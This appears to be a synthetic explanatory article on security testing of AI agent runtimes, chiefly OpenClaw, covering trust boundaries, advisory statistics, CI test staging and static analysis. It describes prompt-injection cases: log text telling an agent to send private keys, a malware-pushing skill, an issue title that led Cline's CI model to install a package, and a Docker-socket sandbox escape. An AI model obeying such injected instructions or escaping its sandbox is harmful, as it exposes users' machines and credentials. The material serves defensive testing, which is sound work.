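# Security testing of AI agent runtimes and plugins, from code change to release

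## Agent runtimes, plugins and the boundaries that tests must check

An AI agent runtime is a program that runs a large language model in a loop and carries out the actions named in the model's output, such as running shell commands, editing files, making web requests and sending messages to other people. Because the runtime turns the model's text into effects on a real computer, a security flaw in the runtime can do real damage. Many runtimes also accept add-ons written by strangers. Security testing means trying to make this software violate its security guarantees, preferably before users get a new version. For instance, a tester might try to get the runtime to run a command for someone who has no right to give one.

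OpenClaw is an open-source runtime that people install on their own machines and message through Telegram, Slack, WhatsApp and a dozen other platforms. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January. Its developers publish its security model and test schedule. Outside researchers have filed hundreds of advisories against it, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, usually with fixes.

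### One request, from message to reply

Suppose Alice runs OpenClaw on a server at home and asks it on Telegram to find the errors in last night's build log and send them to her team. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) maps the components that such a message passes through, and OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the order of events. The request crosses several trust boundaries, points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one and must be checked.

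1. Telegram delivers the message to a channel adapter, the component that connects one messaging platform to the runtime. The adapter compares the sender with an allowlist and works out which conversation the message belongs to. This is the first trust boundary: anybody on Telegram can write to the bot, and only people on the list should get through.
2. The Gateway, OpenClaw's central process, queues the message. It also authenticates every other program that connects to it, such as the command-line client and the process that runs commands. The boundary here lies between an arbitrary network connection and one with authority over the agent.
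3. The runtime assembles the text that the model will read, known as the context window: standing instructions, the instructions of installed skills, files from the workspace, the conversation so far. Text from outsiders crosses a boundary when it lands next to text from the operator.
4. The runtime sends all this to the model's provider, and a response streams back. It contains a tool call, a structured request to run, say, a search command on the log file.
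5. The runtime intercepts the call before anything happens. A plugin can block it, and the operator's tool policy may have removed the tool altogether. For shell commands on the host machine there is a further check, described in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*: the policy, a list of permitted commands and, where the operator has asked for it, a human must all agree. At this boundary model output becomes action.
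6. The command runs, either inside a Docker container or directly on Alice's server with full access to its files. If there is a container, its wall is a trust boundary too.
7. The runtime trims the result and adds it to the context window, then calls the model again. The contents of the log have now crossed the same boundary as in step 3. Further tool calls go round the loop; sending the errors to Alice's team is one of them. When none remain, the runtime delivers its reply and saves the transcript.

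On a default installation, step 5 checks less than it appears to. Commands on the host run without an approval prompt, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists this as intended behaviour for a machine with one trusted operator. In the same document, OpenClaw promises isolation between separate Gateways but not between people who share one. So if a tester gets one user's agent to read another user's transcript on a shared Gateway with default settings, the developers would not consider it a flaw. Testers need a written statement of what the runtime is meant to protect before they can test whether it does.

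The container in step 6 is an example of a sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, network, processes and credentials that the agent's tools can reach. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that the sandbox determines where tools run, while tool policy determines which tools the model can call. The policy allows or denies tools by name. An operator who denies the file-writing tool but allows the shell has not made the agent read-only, because shell commands can also write files. Any host folder that the configuration mounts into the container is visible inside the sandbox, and writable unless the operator makes it read-only.

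### Plugins, skills and MCP servers

The word "plugin" often covers add-ons with very different capabilities. In OpenClaw, a native plugin is code that the Gateway loads into its own process. It can add tools, network routes, background services and hooks that run at set points in the loop. OpenClaw's *Plugins (Extensions)* states that this code is not sandboxed and that a malicious plugin amounts to arbitrary code execution inside the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, a newer document, still describes native plugins as loading in-process. The operator's tool policy can hide a plugin's tools from the model, but a hostile plugin can act without the model because its code runs when the Gateway loads it, and none of the checks in step 5 stop it.

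OpenClaw's *Skills* defines a skill as a markdown file of instructions on how and when the agent should use tools, sometimes accompanied by scripts. Loading the file doesn't execute anything, so a hostile skill has to work through the model's tool calls, which the runtime can still check, or through the user. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill that targeted the user. It posed as a Yahoo Finance helper and insisted on a "required" utility, which was malware. The model was meant to pass the installation instructions to the user, who would run them by hand, so the command policy would never check them. OpenClaw advises treating third-party skills as untrusted code, even though most of them contain little code. A plugin can also ship its own skills, so the two categories overlap.

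An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to a runtime over the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. The server can be a local process or a remote service. Either way, it runs outside the runtime's process, so it is more separate from the runtime than a native plugin is. However, a local server still has whatever file access the operating system gives it, and the model reads whatever any server returns.

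Servers also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. The maintainers say on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that these labels are hints, which a client must distrust unless it trusts the server. To find out whether a "read-only" tool changes files, a tester therefore has to check the files. The protocol's July specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) made such tests simpler by removing the opening handshake and the protocol-level session, so a tester can now send a single tool request without setting up a session first.

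### What is different for a tester

In an ordinary application, the programmer's code determines what happens, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to find a bug in it. Suwansathit and colleagues write that in an agent the model's output is "itself a control signal", which means that anyone who can influence the model's input text has some influence over the commands it issues.

Prompt injection is the use of that influence to make the model follow an attacker's instructions, through text placed in data it reads. For example, whoever contributed the code under test could put a line in Alice's build log telling the agent to attach her private keys to the message. That person would not need access to her Telegram account. Suwansathit and colleagues found advisories in which hostile text appeared in Slack channel descriptions, error log headers, the names of linked resources and file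 paths. Developers had treated all of these as information, but any of them could carry an instruction. The command policy is poor protection here because it receives a well-formed tool call from an authorised session.

Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, describes Tim Kellogg's rule of thumb for keeping two kinds of tools apart. Red tools expose the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue tools perform actions that an attacker should never be able to trigger. The rule is easy to check because it needs only labels, but it also rules out a lot of useful work. For example, it would block Alice's request, which needs a red tool to read the log and a blue tool to message the team.

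The OpenClaw trust model tells operators to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit what a manipulated model can reach. A May advisory in the vulnerability database OSV (2026) applies this principle. It rates a flaw in the guard between the model and the operator's saved settings as high severity because OpenClaw does not treat the model as a trusted party. Testers can therefore leave the model out, send the runtime the tool call that a hijacked model would emit, and check that the runtime refuses it. Such a test can give the same result every time.

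Tests that include the model can give different results from run to run. Models usually pick each word with some randomness, and providers change models without renaming them, so the same message may produce a harmless tool call in one run and a harmful one in the next. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of safety. If an injection works in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in twenty, twenty runs miss it about 36% of the time, and a tester needs 59 runs to push that below 5%. These tests only estimate how often an attack works, so someone has to decide what rate is tolerable.

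### How a test can pass and be wrong

Developers on a shared project propose each change as a pull request, which others can review before it joins the main code. In continuous integration (CI), servers build and test these changes automatically. OpenClaw's *CI pipeline* describes a process in which each pull request triggers checks that read the code without running it, tests selected according to what the change touches, and a few smoke tests (quick checks of whether the program works at all). A fuller set of checks runs on the main code every hour.

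Every test contains a test oracle, the rule or observation that decides whether the test passed. The oracle is usually a line of code that compares the actual result with the expected one, and it can be wrong. OpenClaw's Telegram adapter used to accept usernames in the allowlist. Every Telegram account has a permanent number, but usernames are optional, and somebody else can claim one after its owner gives it up. An operator who had allowed "@alice" could therefore end up letting a stranger give the agent instructions. One test checked that the runtime accepted a group message from a sender listed by username, and it passed because its oracle treated this unsafe behaviour as correct.

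The fix kept that test but reversed its oracle, which had required the runtime to handle the message once and now requires it not to handle the message at all. The reversed test is a regression test, which developers keep so that a fixed flaw cannot return unnoticed. Suwansathit and colleagues report a very similar case in Nextcloud Talk, where the adapter matched display names that any user could change, and the tests again passed. In both cases, the tests ran the vulnerable code, but whoever wrote them had specified its behavior as correct because they had thought about convenience and not about impersonation.

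### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues collected the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, which came in three waves. They sorted them by the part of the system an attacker would target, related those parts to the stages of an attack, and read selected fixes line by line to find the cause.

| Component | What it controls | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
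| Gateway | Who may connect, and with what authority | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input | Which outside messages reach the agent | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | How tool calls become file, browser and process operations | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | What a sandboxed command can reach | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugin and skill distribution | What third-party add-ons bring in | 28 | 6.0% |
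| Context window | What text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider, links between agents | Remaining interfaces | 6 | 1.3% |

Half of the advisories concern the first two boundaries that Alice's message crosses, before any model is involved. These are mostly familiar web software problems, such as missing authorisation, leaked tokens and unsigned requests. The Gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. Many of the command-policy advisories result from a single decision to judge commands by parsing their text.

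The most important pattern across the rows for testers is that OpenClaw's checks were scattered over many call sites, the places in the code where one part calls another, each with its own rule for whom to trust. Fifteen messaging adapters each had their own way of recognising a sender. Thirteen of the earlier advisories record the same mistake as the Telegram one, made across platforms by developers who used the human-readable name. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, audited once, would have prevented all thirteen. That argument benefits from hindsight, and a shared function with the same mistake would have exposed every platform at once. But testers would have had one function to check instead of fifteen separate implementations.

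Scattered checks also let attackers combine small flaws. In one chain, a tool call could specify the Gateway's address, and the runtime would connect to that address and send its access token. An attacker who got the model to specify his own server would receive the token and could then connect to the real Gateway as an operator. He could use an operator command to rewrite the list of approved shell commands, and then run any command he liked on the host. OpenClaw fixed the flaws separately. Each layer relied on an assumption that seemed reasonable for that layer alone, and no single check covered the whole path from tool call to shell. Tests of each layer in isolation could have passed if they shared its assumptions. To catch such a chain, a test must start with a hostile tool call and check its effects on the host.

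The study is a useful guide to OpenClaw, but it has some flaws. It gives no figure for how often two readers would have put the same advisory in the same category, and parts of its detailed analysis still rest on a February snapshot of 190 advisories. The command policy was the largest group in that snapshot, at 24%, but had fallen to third two months later. The ranking is a weak guide to other projects because it can change that much within one project.

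Advisory counts depend on where people looked and what the project agreed to publish, as well as on where the flaws are. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or the sandbox, so the 11 advisories for the context window are a poor measure of how easily text can steer the model. When fifteen adapters copy one error, they produce many advisories, while a runtime with a single chat window would produce one or none. A runtime that starts its plugins as separate, confined processes would have boundaries to defend that OpenClaw's native plugins lack. The counts also lack a denominator, such as hours of searching or lines of code per component, so 121 advisories for the gateway against 28 for plugins don't show that gateways in general are more dangerous than plugins.

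## How tests are divided by when they run and what a failure blocks

Developers spread their tests over several stages. Running every test on every change would find flaws soonest, but it would delay even small fixes, such as a corrected error message. OpenClaw, for example, allows three and a half hours for just one of its release jobs, which tests upgrades.

### The stages

- A per-change check runs automatically on each proposed change before it joins the main code. The contributor is still at work on the change and can fix it straight away.
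- An after-merge test runs on the main code itself. It is the first test of changes that passed separately and may break each other.
- A scheduled test starts at a set time, whether or not anyone has changed the code. It can find problems that begin outside the repository, such as a new model version or a newly published vulnerability in a dependency.
- A release gate is the set of blocking checks that a release candidate must pass before publication. The candidate is the exact package that the developers propose to publish.
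- A test after publication downloads the package from the public registry, as a user would. It comes too late to prevent the release, but it can prompt a new one.

OpenClaw's hourly run on main is both a scheduled test and an after-merge test. It counts here as an after-merge test because its purpose is to check the changes contributors merged in the past hour.

Tests at different stages also examine different things. According to the September version of OpenClaw's *Release validation workflows*, ordinary CI tests the source tree, while the package tests install a single packaged file the way a user would. If the packaging script leaves out a file the runtime needs, the product won't start even if every test of the source tree passes.

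### Running a test and enforcing it

A blocking check stops a merge or a release when it fails, while an advisory check only reports the failure. Whether a check is blocking is independent of how early it runs, though people often assume that early checks are blocking.

The February 2026 *CI Workflow Map* for ZeroClaw, another open-source agent runtime, lists a security audit of third-party packages that ran on every pull request but could not block a merge. By June, according to ZeroClaw's *CI & Actions*, a dependency check ran at the same point and did block merges. The schedule alone would not show this change.

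A test that runs late can also be advisory. OpenClaw's *Plugin Prerelease* describes an inspection of plugin packages that runs before a release and only produces a report for maintainers. A failure in the hourly run on main also blocks nothing by itself, because the faulty code has already merged and OpenClaw's *Release policy* states that failures on main are no reason to delay a release. Somebody has to read the result and repair the code. The same test may still block a release later if the release gate includes it.

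OpenClaw also uses the hourly results to classify pull request failures. When a job fails, a script compares the failure with the latest hourly run and labels it as pre-existing, new or unknown. The label saves contributors from searching for a bug that someone else introduced, but it doesn't change whether their pull request passes.

A blocking check also needs a rule for missing results. In September, OpenClaw described a single required check that waits for every job selected for a change and fails if any of them fails, stops early or skips without a valid reason. Without the rule about skips, a misconfigured security test that never started would look the same as one that passed. OpenClaw now makes an exception when a newer hourly run displaces an iOS job. The required check can then pass, with a notice that a later run must do the work. In an emergency, maintainers could also bypass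 the check for certain signed merges, which left an audit record.

### The argument for dividing tests

The usual argument is that flaws take less work to fix when developers find them early, but slow or unreliable checks hold up every change, even those without flaws. Fast, deterministic checks should therefore run on each change, and slow or variable ones should run later.

OpenClaw provides some evidence for the first premise. Its developers moved a group of architecture checks from pull requests to the hourly run. According to OpenClaw's *Scope selection*, four import cycles (modules that import each other in a loop) and two pieces of code that broke the project's database query rules then reached main. The cycle check takes about 57 seconds and the database check about 35. The developers put both back on pull requests, apparently because they decided that letting those six problems through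 was worse than the added time.

Delay affects security flaws differently from ordinary bugs. Attackers can't exploit code that nobody runs, so the potential harm rises sharply when the code is published. For most users, it hardly matters whether a sandbox flaw is found just before a merge or an hour after, as long as it is found before the release. The exceptions are users of OpenClaw's development channel, which follows main and so delivers new flaws almost at once. Late discovery also makes the faulty change harder to find. If sixteen changes merged within the hour and one of them broke a test, finding it by halving the list each time takes four more runs.

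A slow check delays a change only when it finishes last. OpenClaw restored its cycle check by running it alongside other checks, which required an extra machine setup but added little waiting. The limit is then the machine budget, which is why OpenClaw took a set of scenario tests, known as QA Smoke, off most pull requests in September. The tests used about five machine-minutes per change, and the developers accepted that some regressions would appear one push after the merge.

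Unreliable checks are a bigger problem than their individual failure rates suggest. Suppose a suite has 200 tests, each of which fails falsely in 0.1% of runs, independently of the others. The chance that they all pass on a clean change is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so the suite stops about 18% of the changes that have nothing wrong with them. Real false failures often arrive together, for example when a network fault breaks thirty tests at once. That lowers the share of changes stopped for the same average failure rate. But even at half that share, contributors would soon learn to press the rerun button without reading the log.

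Automatically rerunning failed tests blocks fewer clean changes, but it also hides real flaws that appear only sometimes. If a test has to fail twice in a row to block a change, the same suite stops only about 0.02% of clean changes. But suppose a timing error lets a command escape the sandbox in 10% of runs. Requiring two failures reduces the chance of catching it from 10% to 1%.

According to OpenClaw's *Full release validation*, the release process never reruns failed jobs automatically. Under the release policy, a release lead must classify every failure as a blocker or a flake, may rerun a flake at most twice on the same commit, and must keep the original failure on record. This is slower than rerunning jobs automatically, and it depends on the lead's judgement about failures that may look identical in the log.

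The conclusion of the argument treats "fast" and "deterministic" as if they went together. An upgrade test can be slow and still give the same answer each time, so moving it earlier is only a matter of money. A single prompt-injection attempt against a live model may take half a minute, but its answer varies. For an attack that succeeds in 2% of runs, the number of independent runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

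n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3,

or 149 runs in practice. At half a minute each, that is about 75 minutes for one wording of one attack. A single run on each pull request would miss the attack 98% of the time, and contributors would see a row of green ticks.

A tester gets a clearer answer from 149 runs against one release candidate than from five runs a night over thirty nights. If the runtime and the model have changed during those nights, the combined total means little. The matching test without a model, which sends the forbidden tool call straight to the runtime, can run on every change and block the change if the test fails.

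A better rule weighs what a test saves against what it costs. Let c be the cost of running the test once, and let q be the share of changes in which it finds a flaw that the other checks at that stage would miss. If fixing such a flaw costs E early and L late, the early run is worthwhile when

q × (L − E) > c.

For a test of Gateway authentication, L includes the harm of releasing a flaw that gives attackers access to users' machines, so the test can be worth running on every change even if q is tiny. For a spelling check, L and E are about the same. OpenClaw's figures for the restored checks give c and the number of escapes, but not the number of changes in that period, so they are not enough to calculate q.

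### Choosing tests by changed files

Even OpenClaw's fast tests are too numerous to run in full on every pull request, so a script selects some of them. It lists the files that a change touches and finds the tests assigned to that part of the code. It also adds tests that import the changed files, directly or through other files, plus certain protected regression tests and six files of general smoke tests. The script has its own unit tests, which is sensible because a mistake in it can stop any other test from running without causing a visible failure.

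The method is weakest at catching flaws that span components. In the attack chain described earlier, a Gateway address in a tool call led to the list of approved commands. A change to the code that handles the address does not touch the command policy, and that code may not import the policy, so the selector could skip the policy's tests. A test of the whole path would catch the flaw, but someone has to configure the selector to run it at the right times.

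Many dependencies also don't appear in the imports. OpenClaw's documentation mentions code that loads only while the Gateway is shutting down, scripts that copy files, and tests that use handwritten stand-ins for real components. Plugins that the runtime loads dynamically are another case. In July, OpenClaw kept a list of exceptions for a tool that looks for unused files, because the tool could not trace such plugins. The developers add "watches", rules that run a particular test whenever a particular file changes, but these cover only the gaps they already know about.

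A common approach is to run every test when the scope of a change is unclear. An April test of OpenClaw's selector checked that a change to the CI workflow file switched on every group of tests, and in July the local checks still treated unknown configuration changes the same way. This helps when the selector cannot match a file to specific tests, but not when a hidden import causes it to return an incomplete list that looks complete.

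Full runs also use a lot of computing time, and by October OpenClaw had mostly stopped using them as a fallback for runtime tests. If the selector cannot narrow the tests to a limited set, the first CI job now fails and the change cannot merge. Static checks still fall back to a full run. Blocking the change is as safe as running everything, but someone then has to fix the selection. Neither approach catches the hidden imports, so OpenClaw relies on the hourly run for those, which does not use the list of changed files.

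File selection can also miss tests after the merge. OpenClaw has an optional mode that tests main after each push, selecting tests based only on the files in that push. If a newer push cancels a waiting run, the next run does not include the cancelled run's files, so a test that only those files would have selected may not run until somebody edits the same area again. The hourly run closes this gap for the tests it includes, but some tests run only before a release.

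### OpenClaw's schedule in late 2026

Full Release Validation is OpenClaw's umbrella process for testing one exact commit and the packages built from it. The table draws on *Scope selection* (October), the CI overview and release policy (November), and OpenClaw's *Release validation workflows* (December), with the nightly scenario tests taken from the September documentation. Failures of tests in the pull request column normally block the merge. The last column shows how a failure affects publication.

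| Test | Pull request | Hourly on main | Nightly or other schedule | Full Release Validation | Failure at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static checks | Selected by changed files | Whole repository | – | Whole repository | Documents conflict |
| Core tests | Affected tests and six smoke files | All | – | All | Documents conflict |
| Plugin tests | Changed plugins and code that depends on them | All | – | All, plus container tests | Advisory |
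| Browser tests with a real Gateway | None by default | Main set | – | All | Documents conflict |
| Scenario tests (QA) | None | Selected | Live scenarios nightly | All smoke scenarios | Advisory |
| Upgrade from a published version | None | From the latest release | Wider test weekly | Several versions and systems | Blocks |
| Clean installation | None | None | Nightly, 03:17 UTC | Yes | Blocks |
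| Known vulnerabilities in dependencies | None | None | Daily | Yes | Warning only |

The conflict in the last column is between two OpenClaw documents of the same date. The CI overview classes ordinary CI, tests across operating systems, and performance tests as advisory evidence for publishing OpenClaw's packages. The release policy requires the CI gate and Gateway checks on Linux, Windows and macOS to succeed, and it calls performance checks blocking for stable releases. It also requires Full Release Validation as a whole to succeed. The policy allows exceptions for certain live-provider and Telegram failures, but those are too narrow to explain the difference. Both documents make installation, upgrade and package integrity checks blocking. To find out whether the other checks block a release, an outsider would have to look at what happened in an actual one.

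The Gateway accounted for more advisories than any other component, yet the browser tests that use a real Gateway don't run on an ordinary pull request, even when the contributor has edited those tests. Narrower Gateway tests still run, and a contributor can request the browser tests with a label. OpenClaw acknowledges that a flaw only a deferred test can catch may now be found after the merge.

### How tests moved during 2026

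OpenClaw's schedule looked quite different in July.

| Test | July | September | November–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plugin suite | At release | At release | Hourly and at release |
| Upgrade from a published version | Daily and at release | Affected pull requests, pushes to main, release | Hourly and at release |
| QA Smoke | Pull requests and pushes that touched the runtime | Pushes to main, and pull requests that touched the tests' own area | Selected runs on main, and at release |
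| Dependency vulnerabilities | Every code pull request | Every code pull request, blocking | Daily, and as a warning at release |

OpenClaw's stage table from July lists the full set of plugin tests as release-only, so a change to shared code could break a bundled plugin without anyone noticing until a maintainer started release validation. By October the tests ran every hour, so someone might notice such a fault the same morning.

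OpenClaw moved its upgrade tests earlier, then partly reversed the change. In September, a change to the updater had to pass an upgrade from the latest published release before it could merge. On 12 October, OpenClaw still required one such test for changes to the updater and the database code around it. Two weeks later, the developers had deferred that test too, even for changes to the updater itself. They explained that the deferred jobs had often determined how long pull requests took and overlapped with other tests. The overlap is only partial, because this test is meant to catch incompatibilities that stay hidden when the old and new versions come from the same source code.

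These moves took weeks, so a statement that a project tests upgrades before merging can be true in September and false by November. A security assessment should therefore give the date of the test schedule it used.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

When attackers are using a flaw, each hour of testing leaves users exposed for longer. But a rushed update can be worse if it breaks the updater and users can't receive the next fix. OpenClaw aims to finish validation in about twenty minutes and publish within an hour, but says it needs timing evidence before claiming either figure.

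OpenClaw's rules on reusing old results have become stricter. In June, it told maintainers to fix a failed candidate and rerun the smallest test that proved the fix, repeating the full process only if the change made earlier results out of date. By September, a narrow rerun was no longer enough to authorise publication. OpenClaw's *Top-level stages*, from October, lets a new commit inherit a complete set of results only if it changes nothing except the changelog, so even a one-line security fix needs a new validation.

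The September documentation describes a shortcut for publishing repairs to selected plugins without releasing the whole runtime. A beta prerelease also has a smaller gate, which postpones performance tests and the native apps, so a fix can reach beta users first. However, a final version has to meet the stable requirements even if it goes out on the beta channel, so most users would still have to wait.

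The gate for an urgent release should keep the tests for failures that a second release could not easily repair. These tests check that the package is the right one, that it installs, and that existing users can upgrade to it. The gate should also include the regression test for the flaw, since a release that doesn't fix the flaw still draws attention to it. The slower sandbox and plugin suites could run during and after publication. The list of required checks in OpenClaw's CI overview comes close to this. A hurried fix may open another hole nearby, so the team has to read the late results and be ready to publish again.

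### ZeroClaw's smaller gate

ZeroClaw runs nearly all its automatic tests before the merge. The June gate checks formatting first, because that takes little computing time, and then starts the other jobs in parallel: code-quality rules, builds for three operating systems, the test suite on Linux, a dependency check and a few more. All of them must pass. The maintainers require this gate to stay "deterministic and small", and anyone who wants to add a job needs a clear argument for it.

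Much less testing happens after the merge. The same gate runs again on the main branch, and a daily scan opens an issue if it finds a newly reported vulnerability in a dependency. A maintainer starts each release by hand, and the process stops for human approval before publishing the release and again before publishing the container images. The June map lists no separate stage for installation tests, upgrade tests or repeated attacks on a live model, so the people who approve a release have little new evidence beyond successful builds.

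This arrangement is much easier to understand than OpenClaw's, and a contributor can see at once what a passing result covers. But it has no place for slow tests. In February, to save money, the maintainers stopped running CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for vulnerable patterns, on pull requests and moved it to a schedule. The June map no longer lists CodeQL.

The two projects also moved in opposite directions on vulnerable dependencies. ZeroClaw's check was advisory in February and blocking by June, while OpenClaw's was blocking in September and only a warning by November. ZeroClaw's blocking check forces someone to deal with the problem, but it fits poorly with the rule about determinism. It depends on a vulnerability list that other people update, so an unchanged pull request can pass one day and fail the next, and the blocked contributor may have nothing to do with the dependency.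 OpenClaw's warning lets unrelated work continue and relies on maintainers to act on a daily report. OpenClaw still refuses to publish if a dependency is known malware.

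## Static checks on every code change

A static check examines code, configuration or dependencies without running the program. It needs no model, container or test account, so a project can run it on every pull request, including those from strangers whose code the maintainers don't yet trust enough to run. However, it can only find flaws that are visible in the files it reads.

OpenClaw groups the quickest of these checks in a job named security-fast, which searches for accidentally committed private keys and scans any changed build workflows with the zizmor tool. According to OpenClaw's *CI pipeline jobs*, a document from late 2026, the job runs on every pull request that is not a draft, and if it fails, the required merge check also fails.

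### Secrets

Secret detection looks for credentials in the changed files. One method matches known formats. A private key in the common text format, for instance, starts with a fixed header line. The other method looks for strings that are too random to be ordinary text, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string's characters that are i. Sixteen copies of one letter score 0 bits per character, and sixteen different characters score 4. Access tokens score high, but so do harmless checksums. A weak password such as "alice2026" scores only about 2.9.

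OpenClaw's check looks only for private keys. This should produce few false alarms, but it misses passwords and access tokens. On a public project, opening a pull request publishes any key it contains, so somebody still has to revoke the key even if the check blocks the merge.

### Build workflows and the Cline compromise

A build workflow is a file that tells the CI servers which commands to run, on which event and with which credentials. The actionlint tool checks these files for mistakes such as invalid syntax, and zizmor checks them for security problems. For example, zizmor flags commands that install a package by name, because the installer often fetches the newest version. Specifying a version only partly helps, since the package's dependencies can still change. OpenClaw also runs both tools in a separate job when someone changes the workflows or the rules for checking them.

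Workflow files matter more when an agent works in CI. An ordinary workflow runs commands that a maintainer wrote, but an agent that sorts incoming issues chooses its own commands after reading text that anyone can write.

Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installs, added such a workflow on 21 December 2025. *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), the researcher who discovered the flaw, and Cline's *Post-mortem* give the same account of how it worked. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt of a Claude model that had access to a shell. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package. When he tested it on a copy of the repository, the model installed the package in every attempt, and the package's install script could then run any command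 he chose.

The workflow's GitHub token could not push code, but an attacker could still tamper with releases through the cache. GitHub lets a repository's workflows share this cache, which stores files between runs to save time. An attacker could fill it with more than 10 GB of junk so that GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then add poisoned ones under the same names. The nightly release workflow would load these and run the attacker's code, which would have access to Cline's publishing tokens. The tokens for nightly versions could also publish ordinary releases.

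Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and published it on 9 February, after several attempts to reach the maintainers failed. The maintainers then removed the workflow within half an hour, but they deleted the wrong npm token when replacing the publishing tokens. On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which was available for about eight hours. One added script installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. This did little harm because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the script could have installed any other software the same way.

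The maintainers present the issue-sorting workflow as the cause. Khan found failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February that looked like cache poisoning, but he could not establish how the intruder first got in. He calls the workflow only the most obvious path.

Some static checks would have missed the vulnerability in this workflow. The workflow's token had limited permissions, so a search for excessive permissions would have found little. A rule against installing packages by name would probably have flagged a line in the nightly workflow, but that line was not the vulnerability. The rule could not have flagged the malicious installation, because the model wrote that command at run time.

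Two other rules would have been more useful. One flags any workflow that outsiders can trigger and that gives an agent both text from outsiders and access to a shell. Khan notes that Aikido Security had already published this pattern. The other forbids caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials. A scanner can apply each rule by reading a single file, which helps here because the issue-sorting workflow did not mention the cache. To find a link between the two workflows, a scanner would have had to know how GitHub shares the cache.

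Cline has since removed the caches from its publishing workflows and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a particular workflow run. It also says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. In GitHub's design for agentic workflows, actionlint, zizmor and a third tool, poutine, scan the workflows, and the agent then runs with read-only permissions to limit the damage from anything the scanners miss.

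### Dependencies

A dependency audit reads the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project uses, including indirect dependencies. It then looks up each version in a database of known vulnerabilities. This works well for old flaws in popular packages, but it can't detect a malicious release before someone reports it, which is when the release is most dangerous.

For the Cline release, the delay was about 52 hours. Its entry in the OSV database, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), appeared on 19 February. The release was current for eight hours, and an audit that relied on this entry would have passed it throughout that time. A simpler rule that flags any update that adds an install script would have caught it immediately. However, many legitimate packages have install scripts, so a person would have to review each flagged update.

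If an outside contributor changes OpenClaw's dependencies in a way that needs review, a maintainer or administrator must approve the change with a comment. One named maintainer is responsible for handling failures of the daily audit. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled and maintenance workflows*, the audit command returns one exit code for a clean result, another for findings or errors, and a third for incomplete coverage.

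### Pattern rules and types

A pattern rule searches for code of a particular shape, such as any call to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. OpenClaw runs OpenGrep, a scanner that applies such rules, on the lines that a pull request changes. Pattern rules are quick, and a contributor can easily see why one matched. But they also flag harmless code, such as a call to `eval` on a fixed string, and they can miss a hostile command that reaches the shell through a function no rule mentions.

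Many projects already run a type checker, which can also protect a security fix. In the Nextcloud Talk flaw, the adapter accepted display names that anyone could copy. The matching function could report a sender match by "id" or by "name", and the fix removed "name" from the permitted results. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that any code that still handles a match by name now causes a type error. This only works after somebody has found the flaw, because a type checker cannot determine which of two text fields a stranger can change.

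### Data-flow analysis

Data-flow analysis follows values through a program. The user defines sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where that data could do harm. The tool traces data through assignments, function arguments and return values, and reports any path from a source to a sink that does not pass through a function marked as a validator.

In the following example, the model asks for a folder on the host, and the runtime makes that folder visible inside a Docker container.

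```
function on_mount_request(reply):
    path = parse_tool_call(reply).path          # source: the model's text
    path = not_blocked(path)                    # validator
    run("docker", "create", "-v", path + ":/data", IMAGE)    # sink

function on_log_request(reply):
    path = parse_tool_call(reply).path          # source: the model's text
    path = only_known(path)                     # validator
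    run("docker", "create", "-v", path + ":/data", IMAGE)    # sink

function not_blocked(path):
    if path in ["/etc", "/var/run/docker.sock"]: refuse
    return path

function only_known(path):
    if path not in ["/srv/logs", "/srv/builds"]: refuse
    return path
```

If nobody has marked either function as a validator, the tool reports both paths, because each function returns the model's text unchanged.

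The report on `on_mount_request` is a true finding. The validator for `on_mount_request` rejects the Docker socket, a file through which programs control Docker, but accepts `/var/run`, the folder that contains it. A hijacked model could request that folder, use the socket to start a second container with access to the whole disk, and escape the sandbox. The report on `on_log_request` is a false alarm, because `only_known` accepts only two folders, both meant for the agent.

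A developer who is tired of false alarms may mark both functions as validators, and the tool will then report neither path. It would be better to mark only `only_known` and test it separately, because the tool can establish that a value passes through a check but not that the check is correct.

OpenClaw had a similar flaw. It passed the folders in its sandbox settings to Docker without validating them. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the fix added a 208-line validation module that refuses certain folders and any parent folder that would expose them.

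The version of that check printed in their study still allows a request for the entire disk. To recognise a parent folder, it adds a slash to the requested path and looks for blocked paths that begin with the result. For the root folder `/`, the result is `//`, and no blocked path begins that way. The printed code may be a simplified version of the real module, but a data-flow tool that treats this function as a validator would not report the flaw.

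The choice of sources matters as much. General-purpose queries mostly start from web requests and similar input, so tool-call arguments have to be added for an agent runtime. Some sources are easy to overlook, such as login tokens, which developers usually think of as something to protect. GitLab's advisory database describes a flaw in which OpenClaw put a login token's data into a shell command when saving the token on macOS, so the token could have carried commands for the shell to run.

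### OpenClaw's CodeQL scan

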